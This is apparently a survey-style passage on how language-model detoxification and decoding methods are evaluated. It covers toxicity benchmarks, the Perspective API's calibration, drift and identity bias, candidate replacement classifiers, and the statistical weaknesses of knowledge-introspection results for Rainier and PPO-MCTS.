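Some researchers still run the original test on GPT-2, as *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) does with the smallest version. Many others now use a "challenging" subset of about 1,200 prompts. This subset probably comes from the 1,225 prompts that Gehman and colleagues selected because each of their five models had written at least one continuation scoring 0.9 on them. Toxicity scores are much higher on this subset than on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts.

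Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, used 1,199 challenging prompts and re-scored every method, because Perspective itself changes over time. They compared two guided decoding methods, RAD and SASA, with their own method, TIDE. RAD adjusts token probabilities with a reward model, while SASA uses differences between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's internal representations. TIDE leaves decoding alone and makes small changes to the numerical representation of the prompt. Each cell gives the expected maximum toxicity, then the toxicity probability:

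| Method | GPT-2 Large, 3 samples, temperature 0.1 | GPT-2 Large, 25 samples, temperature 1.0 | Qwen3-4B, 25 samples, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.591; 63.9% | 0.912; 99.1% | 0.589; 63.7% |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.134; 4.6% | 0.366; 22.6% | 0.481; 49.2% |
| SASA, strength 100 | 0.579; 62.1% | 0.448; 44.3% | 0.558; 59.5% |
| TIDE | 0.156; 0.3% | 0.324; 0.0% | 0.233; 0.0% |

SASA seems to have little effect on GPT-2 in the first setting, but it more than halves the toxicity probability in the second. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that a low temperature concentrates the probability on very few tokens, so SASA's adjustments rarely change which one the model picks. Results on GPT-2 also transfer poorly to the newer model. RAD removes more than three quarters of GPT-2's toxicity probability in the second setting but less than a quarter of Qwen3's. TIDE's zeros are less impressive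 than they look because it keeps adjusting the prompt until Perspective scores the continuation below 0.5, the threshold the test uses.

Names and definitions vary too. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) keeps both worst-case measures with 25 samples but scores the text with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) also uses Detoxify, as does *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), which reports a plain average score. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports the toxic fraction and a "max toxic value", which is the highest score in the entire test set and so depends on a single text.

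Chat models complicate the task because they have learned to follow instructions and may refuse to continue a text. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning reduced the expected maximum toxicity from 0.35 to 0.22 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.84 to 0.56 on toxic ones. The toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell from 98.75% to 62.79%. Zhang and colleagues describe this second measure as an average score, but an average of 98.75% would exceed the expected maximum of 0.84, so they probably used the standard definition.

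A refusal counts as non-toxic, so a low score can reflect either non-toxic continuations or refusals. The instructions also affect what the test measures. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tests reasoning models on toxic prompts under three system prompts: one asks for a continuation, one demands toxic text, and one forbids it even if the user requests it. The second tests whether a model obeys a harmful instruction, whereas the original test was meant to measure accidental toxicity.

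*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is the main multilingual version. It contains 25,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, mostly from real web pages, with translations used where toxic text was scarce. Each prompt is half of a document rather than half of a sentence, so the prompts average about 400 tokens. Jain and colleagues tested 62 models on a smaller sample, generating 10 continuations of up to 512 tokens per prompt. Base models had higher average toxicity than instruction-tuned ones.

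Jain and colleagues reported mainly average toxicity because they found similar trends with all three of their measures, but the measures can rank models very differently. Among six multilingual models tested on languages with plentiful training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average toxicity (0.197) but the lowest toxicity probability (26.4%). This can happen if a model's toxic texts cluster on a few prompts. Length also varied a lot when models could end their own outputs. The smallest BLOOMZ model wrote only 96 characters on average, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the BLOOMZ model's low toxicity is partly due to its short, poor text.

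Another multilingual set, RTP-LX, contains prompts translated from RealToxicityPrompts. Which method works best can depend on whether the test uses RTP-LX or PolygloToxicityPrompts. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tests versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to refuse harmful requests. Training only on English worked best on RTP-LX, while training on several widely used languages worked best on PolygloToxicityPrompts.

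*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) moves further from the original task. It covers languages used in Singapore, asks chat models to hold conversations and write tweets, and reports the fraction of responses that GPT-4o mini labels hateful. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls for standard tests that go beyond translated English prompts and check whether detoxification suppresses legitimate dialects or text about people's identities.

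## How far automatic toxicity scores can be trusted

Most toxicity results published since 2020 depend on a single classifier, the Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments, and has offered it for free. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used it almost two billion times a day. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The API also scores comments for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, but tests of guided decoding mostly use only the toxicity score.

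Researchers rely on a classifier mainly because there is so much text to score. The standard test produces 250,000 continuations per method, so collecting three human ratings for each would take 750,000 judgements. Rating toxic text is also unpleasant. When Welbl and colleagues surveyed their raters, 62% said it had harmed their well-being more than similar work without such text. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) cites the strain on raters, the cost and the gain in consistency as good reasons for automatic scoring, but also documents one of its worst problems.

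### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw trained Perspective on millions of comments from sources such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by ModsysML, a developer tool. Three to ten people marked whether each comment was toxic, and the share who said yes became the label. A score of 0.7 is therefore a prediction that about seven in ten readers would call the text toxic. The documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives "You are an idiot" as a comment that might score 0.8.

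Researchers disagree about whether toxicity scores can be read as probabilities. Welbl and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated, which means that about 70% of texts scored 0.7 should be toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, call them uncalibrated, noting that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a data set that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of text.

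A toxicity score can overstate the probability that a text is toxic when toxic texts are rarer than in the balanced set. Suppose toxicity is a yes-or-no property and the scores are perfectly calibrated on the balanced set. A score of 0.7 then means odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, that the text is toxic. In a collection where only 5% of texts are toxic, the starting odds are 5 to 95 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then means odds of 2.33 × 5/95, or about 0.12 to 1, which is a probability of 11%.

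So the scores could be calibrated on Jigsaw's reference set and still be far off on a language model's output. Welbl and colleagues partly acknowledge this, warning that the classifier was built for forum comments and not for machine-written text. In their data from a model without detoxification, people were more likely to call a text toxic when its score was higher. That supports using the scores to rank texts, but not reading each score as an exact probability.

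The choice of threshold is also questionable. Jigsaw's documentation recommends 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for researchers who filter training data, because low thresholds increase bias. RealToxicityPrompts and most later work use 0.5, the score at which Jigsaw would expect half of readers to find a text toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues raise two further problems. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions to raters require only one of the two. The service also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, which is enough for a 20-token continuation, but the end of a long chat reply may not be scored.

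### Comparing the scores with human ratings

Welbl and colleagues carried out the most thorough human check of these scores. They compared three ways of detoxifying a 1.4-billion-parameter model, separately and in combination:

- They filtered the training data, removing web pages that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest cut-off left only 22% of the pages.
- They filtered the outputs with a separate classifier, choosing among up to four continuations.
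- They steered the model with PPLM.

For each setting, the researchers prepared 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens. Because few outputs of a detoxified model score high for toxicity, they over-sampled high-scoring continuations and weighted the ratings to correct for this. At least three people, from a pool of 49, rated each continuation as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or unclear. The raters saw the prompt but had to judge only what the continuation added. For example, a continuation that praised a people's folk songs was not toxic, even if the prompt had insulted that people.

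Average human ratings and average Perspective scores fell together and ranked the methods in largely the same order, which is the best evidence for the automatic test. If a method greatly lowers the average Perspective score, people would probably also find its text less toxic.

Toxicity scores are less reliable for individual texts that score high. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than would be expected from the scores, and the gap grew as detoxification became stronger. With the strongest detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false positives.

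Some of this is to be expected from any imperfect classifier. Imagine one that flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones:

| Toxic texts among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 20 | 16 | 100 | 86% |

The classifier is equally good in both rows, but when real toxicity is rare, most of what it flags is false alarms. A further fall in the score may then only mean that the model triggers fewer false alarms.

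Detoxification did not consistently lower the rank correlation between Perspective scores and human ratings of individual texts. Welbl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 without detoxification, 0.30 with the strictest training filter, and 0.17 when they added output filtering. It returned to 0.49 when they added PPLM to both filters, and was 0.59 with PPLM alone. Only three samples from the combination of all three methods scored 0.75 or more, far too few to estimate a false positive rate. The finding about false positives is therefore better supported for strong filtering in general than for any one combination.

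Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.48 across all models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The raters were unsure how to treat sarcasm, neutral reports of war, quotations of toxic text, and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments they rated, so no single score can match everyone's judgement.

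Checking the flagged outputs by hand need not take much work. The PPO model in the Quark paper had a toxicity probability of 4.4% on 10,000 prompts, so only 440 prompts had any continuation above the threshold. A few raters could read the highest-scoring continuation for each of those prompts. This would show how many of these continuations are actually toxic, though it would not catch toxic text that the classifier missed.

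### Text about and by minority groups

The false positives were associated with words for identity groups. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. One of the researchers read 50 such outputs and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. The share of flagged outputs containing the word "Muslim" also rose, from 3.9% to 11.7%.

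Jigsaw has known about this problem since at least 2019, when its slides showed a naively trained model giving "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. Jigsaw's documentation explains that abusive comments in the training data often mention frequently targeted groups, so the model learns to associate those groups' names with abuse.

Detoxification can pass this bias on to the language model. Welbl and colleagues measured each model's loss, its average prediction error per token, on human-written text. Training on filtered data increased the loss on all the text, but more for text about female actors than about male ones, and more for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans. The loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, even though the unfiltered model had predicted that text better than text about any other group.

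The loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for tweets whose language is typical of white Americans. With tweets as prompts, Perspective's scores put the toxicity probability at 22% for African-American English and 14% for white-aligned English, even after the strictest filtering. People who rated 100 samples per setting saw no clear difference, with average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. Much of the gap in Perspective's scores may therefore come from the classifier.

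Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same effect with a medium-sized GPT-2 model and four methods: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and choosing the least toxic of 10 outputs. They used perplexity to measure how well the detoxified models predicted harmless tweets. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 for white-aligned English and 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on white-aligned English before any steering, and almost 400 times with GeDi at high strength.

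Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare each method's outputs with those of plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods produced less toxic text, but they changed the subject more often after prompts in African-American English. Raters preferred GeDi's topicality only half as often after these prompts as after white-aligned ones. The sample is small. Some of the loss in quality comes from using tweets as prompts for methods that had learned from other kinds of comments, but this doesn't fully explain the gap between the dialects because both sets of prompts were tweets.

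Welbl and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no loss of grammar, clarity or consistency with the prompt. Their prompts came from general web text, where minority dialects are rare, so an average over the usual test prompts can miss damage that affects those dialects.

Bias can also fail to show up in the loss. If an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can increase the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text. For a text of 100 tokens, a filter that discards 99% of all texts mentioning women would increase the loss by at most ln(100)/100, or 0.046. This is small compared with the unfiltered model's loss of about 2.4, yet the system would almost never write about women. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore not evidence of fairness, though a large gap is still evidence of bias.

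### Scores that change without notice

Jigsaw has also retrained Perspective over the years, usually without telling users. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored in 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01. "Are you developing an IoT product" went from 0.78 to 0.02, and a sentence defining arthropods from 0.84 to 0.11. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic, and the largest increases were for prompts with unusual or compound swear words that the old version had missed. So the newer scores seem better, and thousands of the "toxic prompts" in earlier experiments were probably harmless.

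One likely cause of the changes that Pozzobon and colleagues saw is the new model that Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) described in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. It reads text character by character instead of splitting it into tokens, and a single model handles many languages. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the size of the changes.

They then rescored the stored outputs from HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old and covered 37 language models at the time. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Such a small change can move a model 12 places only if many models have nearly the same score, so those ranks meant little even before the rescoring. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

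UDDIA, a detoxification method that adjusts the model's predictions as it generates text, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months after publication, the figure fell to 23.6%. Researchers who scored a new method in 2023 and compared it with UDDIA's published 2022 figure could therefore have claimed an improvement of almost 10 points for a method that was no better. Rescoring also changed the ranking of methods, with UDDIA ranking as more toxic relative to the others than before and DAPT as less toxic.

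Drift in toxicity scores casts doubt on small gaps between results from different years. The PPO model that Liu and colleagues trained in 2023 scored 0.03 lower than the original from 2022, a difference that drift alone could produce. The further drop with PPO-MCTS is more reliable, provided that they scored the PPO and PPO-MCTS outputs at about the same time.

Pozzobon and colleagues propose rescoring all the outputs in a comparison together, with the same version of the classifier. If earlier researchers have not released their outputs, their published scores should count as out of date. New papers should release their outputs along with the scores and the date of scoring. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest scoring a fixed control set of texts each time. If the control scores change, every model needs rescoring.

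Prompts also need to be rescored. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the continuations and kept the 2020 labels for the prompts, models looked less toxic than when they rescored both. This is probably because the prompts labelled toxic in 2020 included harmless ones about football clubs and arthropods, which rarely lead to toxic text.

### One tool to label, filter and grade

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data, 50 to measure online discussion, and 83 as a baseline for other classifiers. The remaining 18 critiqued it.

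Their main criticism is that the same tool labelled the training data, filtered it, and then scored the resulting models. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags a friendly sentence about gay people as toxic. Filtering removes such sentences from the training data, the model learns to write fewer of them, and Perspective then gives the model a better score. The error looks like progress at every stage, and only an independent check, such as human ratings, can reveal it.

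Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the resulting model. For their output filter, they used a separate classifier to avoid this overlap. But that classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a data set released by Jigsaw, so it may well have shared some of Perspective's biases. A second classifier trained on similar labels is only a partly independent check.

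Perspective also scores some toxic text too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it missed hate that depends on background knowledge, and gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 when the same insult in English scored 0.97. A guided decoding method could therefore improve its score by replacing swear words with polite contempt, without making the text any less hostile.

The claim of circularity is based on the survey and earlier studies. Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how much circularity has inflated published results. They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, including evidence of its biases. Closed competitors may be worse, but nobody would be able to tell.

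Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the tool's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Jigsaw says it is closing the tool because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity service has fallen.

To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026. Researchers can use the archive to see where a new classifier differs from Perspective on the same texts, but not to score the output of a new method. From January 2027, researchers who follow Pozzobon and colleagues' rule will have to rescore both old and new outputs with a different classifier.

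### What could replace Perspective

The main candidates differ in where their definition of toxicity comes from and in whether a researcher can keep using the same version:

| Tool | Source of the definition | Can the version be fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, an open-source classifier | Labels from three Jigsaw competitions | Yes |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service | 13 categories set by OpenAI | No, OpenAI may change the model behind the same name |
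| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, language models that check text for safety | A written policy in the prompt | Yes, if researchers also publish the prompt |
| A general AI judge with a written policy | The policy in the prompt | Only while the provider keeps the same model available |

Detoxify is the closest substitute for Perspective. When *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) compared them on outputs from a small Gemma 2 model, their scores had a correlation of 0.91. Switching to Detoxify should therefore preserve most rankings, but probably also many of Perspective's errors. Detoxify's documentation warns that it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent, and that it is biased against vulnerable minorities. There is also no agreed threshold for classifying text as toxic. *ShareChat* (2025) counts chatbot messages as toxic above 0.1, while a reply on GitHub suggests starting at 0.7.

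*Optimus* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 74.5% for OpenAI's endpoint on two kinds of labelled toxic text, compared with 70% for Perspective. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic texts that the tool catches. This modest advantage applies to an older version of the endpoint. Classifiers built on the Llama 2 chat model did better than both.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let researchers write their own definition of toxicity, which improves on a fixed and vague one. But toxicity scores from two papers with different definitions would then measure different things under the same name. Hartmann and colleagues judged these models by their design and did not test them against human ratings.

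Researchers have also begun to use general-purpose AI judges and to check them against human labels. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three experienced researchers label 766 Reddit posts using Perspective's definition and some extra rules. For example, harsh criticism of an AI company was not toxic unless it became rude or insulting. They then gave eight AI detectors a written policy and compared the results with the human labels. The best detector, GPT-5.4-mini, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, which corrects for chance agreement. This figure is not comparable with the 0.48 among Welbl and colleagues' raters, because the Reddit labels came from a few specialists with detailed rules and the posts were written by people, not language models.

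An AI judge can also rate severity, which Perspective was not designed to do. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used language models to rate posts about US immigration from 1 to 5 and found a reasonably strong correlation with human ratings.

Automatic scores can correlate highly with human ratings even when the two differ in strictness. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine language models to rate 5,990 social media comments for hate speech with a questionnaire designed for people. Their ranking of the comments was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the models needed much stronger evidence than people did before they called a comment dehumanising or violent. The models also differed from one another in strictness, and their answers could depend on the order of the questions and on which group a comment was about.

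In a wider test of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful. Replacing a judge with a newer model could therefore lower every method's toxicity probability, just as Jigsaw's silent updates did. Researchers could still compare methods by rescoring everything with the new judge, but the new scores would not be comparable with old published figures.

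*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that raw agreement rates between judges can greatly overstate their consistency when one answer dominates, as it normally does after detoxification. If two judges each flag a random 2% of texts, they agree about 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²), even though their flags are unrelated to toxicity.

For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or fixed versions of open-weight classifiers with calibrated scores. Anyone who uses an AI judge should publish its settings and full instructions, because changing either can change the result.

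## Knowledge introspection: judging generated facts by the answers they improve

The knowledge introspection test scores a generated statement by whether it helps a separate model answer a question, whereas the sentiment and toxicity tests score the generated text directly.

### One question, step by step

One question describes Adam, who spends all his free time watching television, and Hunter, who volunteers, and asks which of them is lazy. The question-answering model chose Hunter. Rainier, the model that writes the statements, produced "Hunter is more active than Adam." When the researchers added this statement to the question, the question-answering model switched to Adam, the right answer.

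The reader stays fixed, so any change in its answer comes from the statement. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021) introduced this approach, using a few handwritten examples to prompt a language model for statements. Rainier, a much smaller model, learned to write such statements.

### How Rainier learned to write statements

Liu and colleagues had no large collection of good statements to train on, so they trained Rainier, a model with 0.77 billion parameters, in two stages. They first trained it to imitate statements that a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote for questions from eight multiple-choice datasets. They then trained it further with PPO, using a reward based on the reader's answers.

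The reader gives each answer option a score, which is the average log-probability of the option's tokens. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one, so it is negative when the reader is wrong. If m₀ is the margin without the statement and m₁ the margin with it, then

reward = ½ × [tanh(m₁) − tanh(m₀)]

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the margin for Adam is −0.5 without the statement and 0.8 with it. The reward is ½ × (0.66 + 0.46) = 0.56. The reward approaches 1 when a statement turns a clearly wrong answer into a clearly right one, and −1 in the opposite case. If the reader already has a margin of 2, the reward can be no more than 0.02, so training concentrates on questions that the reader gets wrong or gets right by only a small margin.

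The reader scored highest when the model generating the statements had been trained in both stages, imitation and PPO. On the five question sets used in the later PPO-MCTS test, the reader averaged 55.07% without statements, 57.00% with statements generated after the imitation stage alone, and 60.36% with statements generated after both stages. When the model was trained with PPO but no imitation stage, the reader averaged 53.68%, which was worse than with no statements.

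At test time, Rainier writes ten statements per question. The reader answers once with each statement and once with none, and the final answer is the option that received the highest probability in any of these attempts. If the highest probabilities are 70% for Adam with one statement and 75% for Hunter with another, the final answer is Hunter. A misleading statement can therefore determine the result if it raises the probability of a wrong option enough.

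### What people thought of the statements

Three language-processing experts rated the statements the reader used for its final answers, without knowing whether each had improved or worsened the answer. They judged 64% to be factually correct and 25% to be false. The remaining 11% were unclear, for example because they were ambiguous or depended on culture. The experts considered 58% helpful for answering the question and 24% harmful.

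These percentages probably don't describe Rainier's statements in general, because the sample must have contained far more changed answers than usual. The experts rated statements for at most 800 questions, and 666 of the statements had changed the reader's answer, 420 from wrong to right and 246 from right to wrong. If the sample were random, those counts would mean an accuracy gain of at least 22 percentage points, about four times the average gain on the five main sets.

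Human ratings partly agreed with the statements' effect on the reader. People found 84% of the statements that corrected an answer helpful, but only 62% of those that made a correct answer wrong harmful. The reward is therefore a reasonable guide to helpfulness, though many of the statements that misled the reader did not seem harmful to people.

### From 29 answers to "12% more useful"

For the PPO-MCTS experiments, Liu and colleagues kept Rainier's trained policy and value models and changed only the decoding. The search ran 10 simulations per token. As in the sentiment and toxicity tasks, it relied on the value model alone, in this case because calculating the true reward requires the correct answer.

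The table compares the search with ordinary nucleus sampling on the development questions of the five sets:

| Question set | Options | Questions | No statement | Ordinary decoding | Guided decoding | Extra correct answers from guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 5 | 1,221 | 61.43% | 65.52% | 65.77% | 3 |
| QASC (science) | 8 | 926 | 43.09% | 52.16% | 52.81% | 6 |
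| PIQA (physical objects and actions) | 2 | 1,838 | 63.66% | 64.09% | 64.42% | 6 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 3 | 1,954 | 53.84% | 55.89% | 56.35% | 9 |
| Winogrande (who or what a sentence refers to) | 2 | 1,267 | 53.35% | 55.80% | 56.20% | 5 |
| Average or total | | 7,206 | 55.07% | 58.69% | 59.11% | 29 |

The last column is a conversion based on the usual development set sizes. These sizes fit the published results, since all 15 accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers. On CommonsenseQA, for example, 65.52% is 800 correct answers and 65.77% is 803.

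Guided decoding raised the average accuracy by 0.42 points. Liu and colleagues also report that it made the statements 12% more useful, where usefulness is the gain over answering without a statement:

- ordinary decoding: 58.69 − 55.07 = 3.62 points
- guided decoding: 59.11 − 55.07 = 4.04 points
- relative increase: 4.04 ÷ 3.62 = 1.12, or 12% more

The calculation is correct, but the same 0.42-point gain is also a 0.7% relative increase in accuracy, or a 1% reduction in wrong answers. The 12% looks large because it is relative to the small gain from ordinary decoding. On PIQA, ordinary statements added 8 correct answers and guided ones added 14, a 75% larger gain. On CommonsenseQA, the gain rose from 50 answers to 53, or 6%. A relative figure like this should always appear next to the absolute gain.

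The choice of question sets also affects the result. The PPO-MCTS test includes only the five sets on which Rainier's statements had raised the reader's accuracy. Rainier was also trained on three others, OpenBookQA, ARC and AI2Science, and its statements slightly lowered accuracy on all three. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the reader had already been trained on those sets.

A larger problem is that the baseline scored lower than it had before. With ordinary decoding, Rainier originally reached 60.36% on these questions, but only 58.69% in the PPO-MCTS experiments. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in computing environment and random variation. The drop is about four times as large as the gain from guided decoding, and it appears on all five sets, which suggests a more systematic cause than unlucky sampling. Even with guided decoding, the reader scored lower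 on every set than in the original Rainier results. It is still fairest to compare the two methods within the same experiments, but an unexplained difference of 1.67 points makes a gain of 0.42 hard to trust.

### Could the gain be chance?

Both decoding methods faced the same questions, so a paired test is the right way to compare them. The standard choice is McNemar's test, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain. It ignores questions that both methods got right or both got wrong. Let b be the number that only guided decoding got right, and c the number that only ordinary decoding got right. If the methods are equally good, b and c should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

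χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The published accuracies reveal that b − c is 29, but not how large b and c are. Here are three invented possibilities:

| Only guided decoding right (b) | Only ordinary decoding right (c) | χ² | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 35 | 8.5 | 0.4% |
| 124 | 95 | 3.8 | 5% |
| 264 | 235 | 1.7 | 19% |

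All three would produce the same published totals. The gain is significant only if exactly one of the two methods is right on at most about 218 questions, or 3% of the total. The number may well be higher, because both methods sample their statements at random, and even two runs of the same method would disagree on some questions.

The CommonsenseQA result cannot be significant on its own. Even if guided decoding gained three answers and lost none, chance alone would produce a 3–0 split in one direction or the other a quarter of the time.

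Accuracy was higher with guided decoding on all five datasets. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen about once in 32 experiments, ignoring ties. This is some evidence that the effect is real, though small.

The experiment was also probably too small to detect such an effect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated how large a gain must be for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Their estimates were roughly 0.55 to 0.68 points for established language benchmarks with between about 5,500 and 9,800 questions, and 1.0 to 1.6 points for those with about 1,800. The gain here is 0.40 points over all 7,206 questions.

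Publishing the answer to each question would let anyone run the paired test. The test would not cover variation between training runs or computing environments, which the unexplained drop in the baseline suggests could matter more. Measuring that variation would require repeating the whole comparison.

### What the score misses

A false statement can lead to the right answer. In one Winogrande question, William hurts his knee during a race against Kyle, and the task is to identify the winner. Rainier generated the statement "William was not able to run the race." This suggests the right answer, Kyle, but contradicts the question, since William was already running when he was hurt. The reward does not distinguish such a statement from a true one, even though it would misinform someone who read it as an explanation.

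A statement can also be a guess at the answer rather than background knowledge. Rainier sees the answer options, and for a riddle about which of several people killed a man, it wrote that the doctor did it. Some of the gain in accuracy could therefore come from a second model attempting the question, especially as Rainier had trained on questions from all five sets.

The results on unfamiliar questions support this concern. On four sets that Rainier had not trained on, its statements raised average accuracy from 39.59% to 41.53%, while statements from GPT-3 raised it to 45.00%. On the five familiar sets, accuracy was higher with Rainier's statements than with GPT-3's, at 60.36% compared with 59.54%. Rainier's statements therefore also help on new questions, but part of its advantage seems to be specific to the sets it trained on.

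A true and relevant statement scores nothing if the reader cannot use it. "Vinyl is a type of plastic" helps with a question about what vinyl would be an odd replacement for, but only if the reader can identify which options could sensibly be made of plastic. Liu and colleagues tested Rainier's statements with four other readers, and accuracy improved with all of them. The gains were largest for small readers that already had some ability to answer the questions. Because usefulness depends on both the statement and the reader, scores obtained with different readers are not comparable.

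The PPO-MCTS paper does not report fluency or human ratings for this task, so it is unknown whether the search produced truer statements or only more persuasive ones. A small human evaluation could check this, since raters would need to read only the statements for questions where the two decoding methods led to different answers. They would judge whether each statement is true and whether it supports the answer or merely asserts it.

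### Does the test still separate models?

Scores on the original test can still rise, since its reader answers only about 59% of the questions correctly. But that reader is a small model from 2020. If a strong model from 2026 wrote the statements, it could often work out the right answer and state it, so the score would mostly reflect how well the writer can answer the questions.

A strong reader, by contrast, leaves few errors for the generated facts to fix. If it answered 95% of the questions correctly without help, only about 360 errors would remain, and 29 more correct answers would fix 8% of them. A separate writer is also less necessary when one model can both write the facts and answer the questions. *Crystal* (2023) already trained a single model to write relevant knowledge and then answer from it, with rewards based on the model's own feedback.

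All five question sets date from 2019 or 2020, and tests of that age often no longer distinguish the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are close to its apparent ceiling and statistically indistinguishable. They found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks, and in 54.5% of those more than five years old. Faulty questions can worsen the problem by making a perfect score impossible. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found misleading prompts and equally correct options in HellaSwag, a similar commonsense test, and developed checks that they also applied to PIQA and Winogrande.

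The questions can still separate models that differ widely in ability. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on Winogrande, SIQA, PIQA and HellaSwag. The four tests ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of about 0.92. But the scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of eight related tasks, mainly tracking people's false beliefs and judging whether physical events make sense. Researchers can therefore still use these questions to compare decoding methods on small models, but a higher score is weak evidence of better general commonsense reasoning.

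## Helpful and harmless dialogue: reward scores, win rates and AI judges

Unlike a commonsense question, a request for advice usually has no right answer, so evaluations of dialogue rely on preferences. People, or models that imitate them, compare two replies and pick the better one. Many of these evaluations take their prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, whose name stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback".

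### Who wrote the conversations

Crowdworkers wrote the human side of each conversation, and language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, wrote the replies. Bai and colleagues recruited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who produced about 80% of the data, and others on the freelancing site Upwork. The researchers vetted workers mainly on their writing rather than on how well they chose between replies.

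At each turn, workers chose one of the two replies and continued the conversation from it. They also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, so the data contain no ties.

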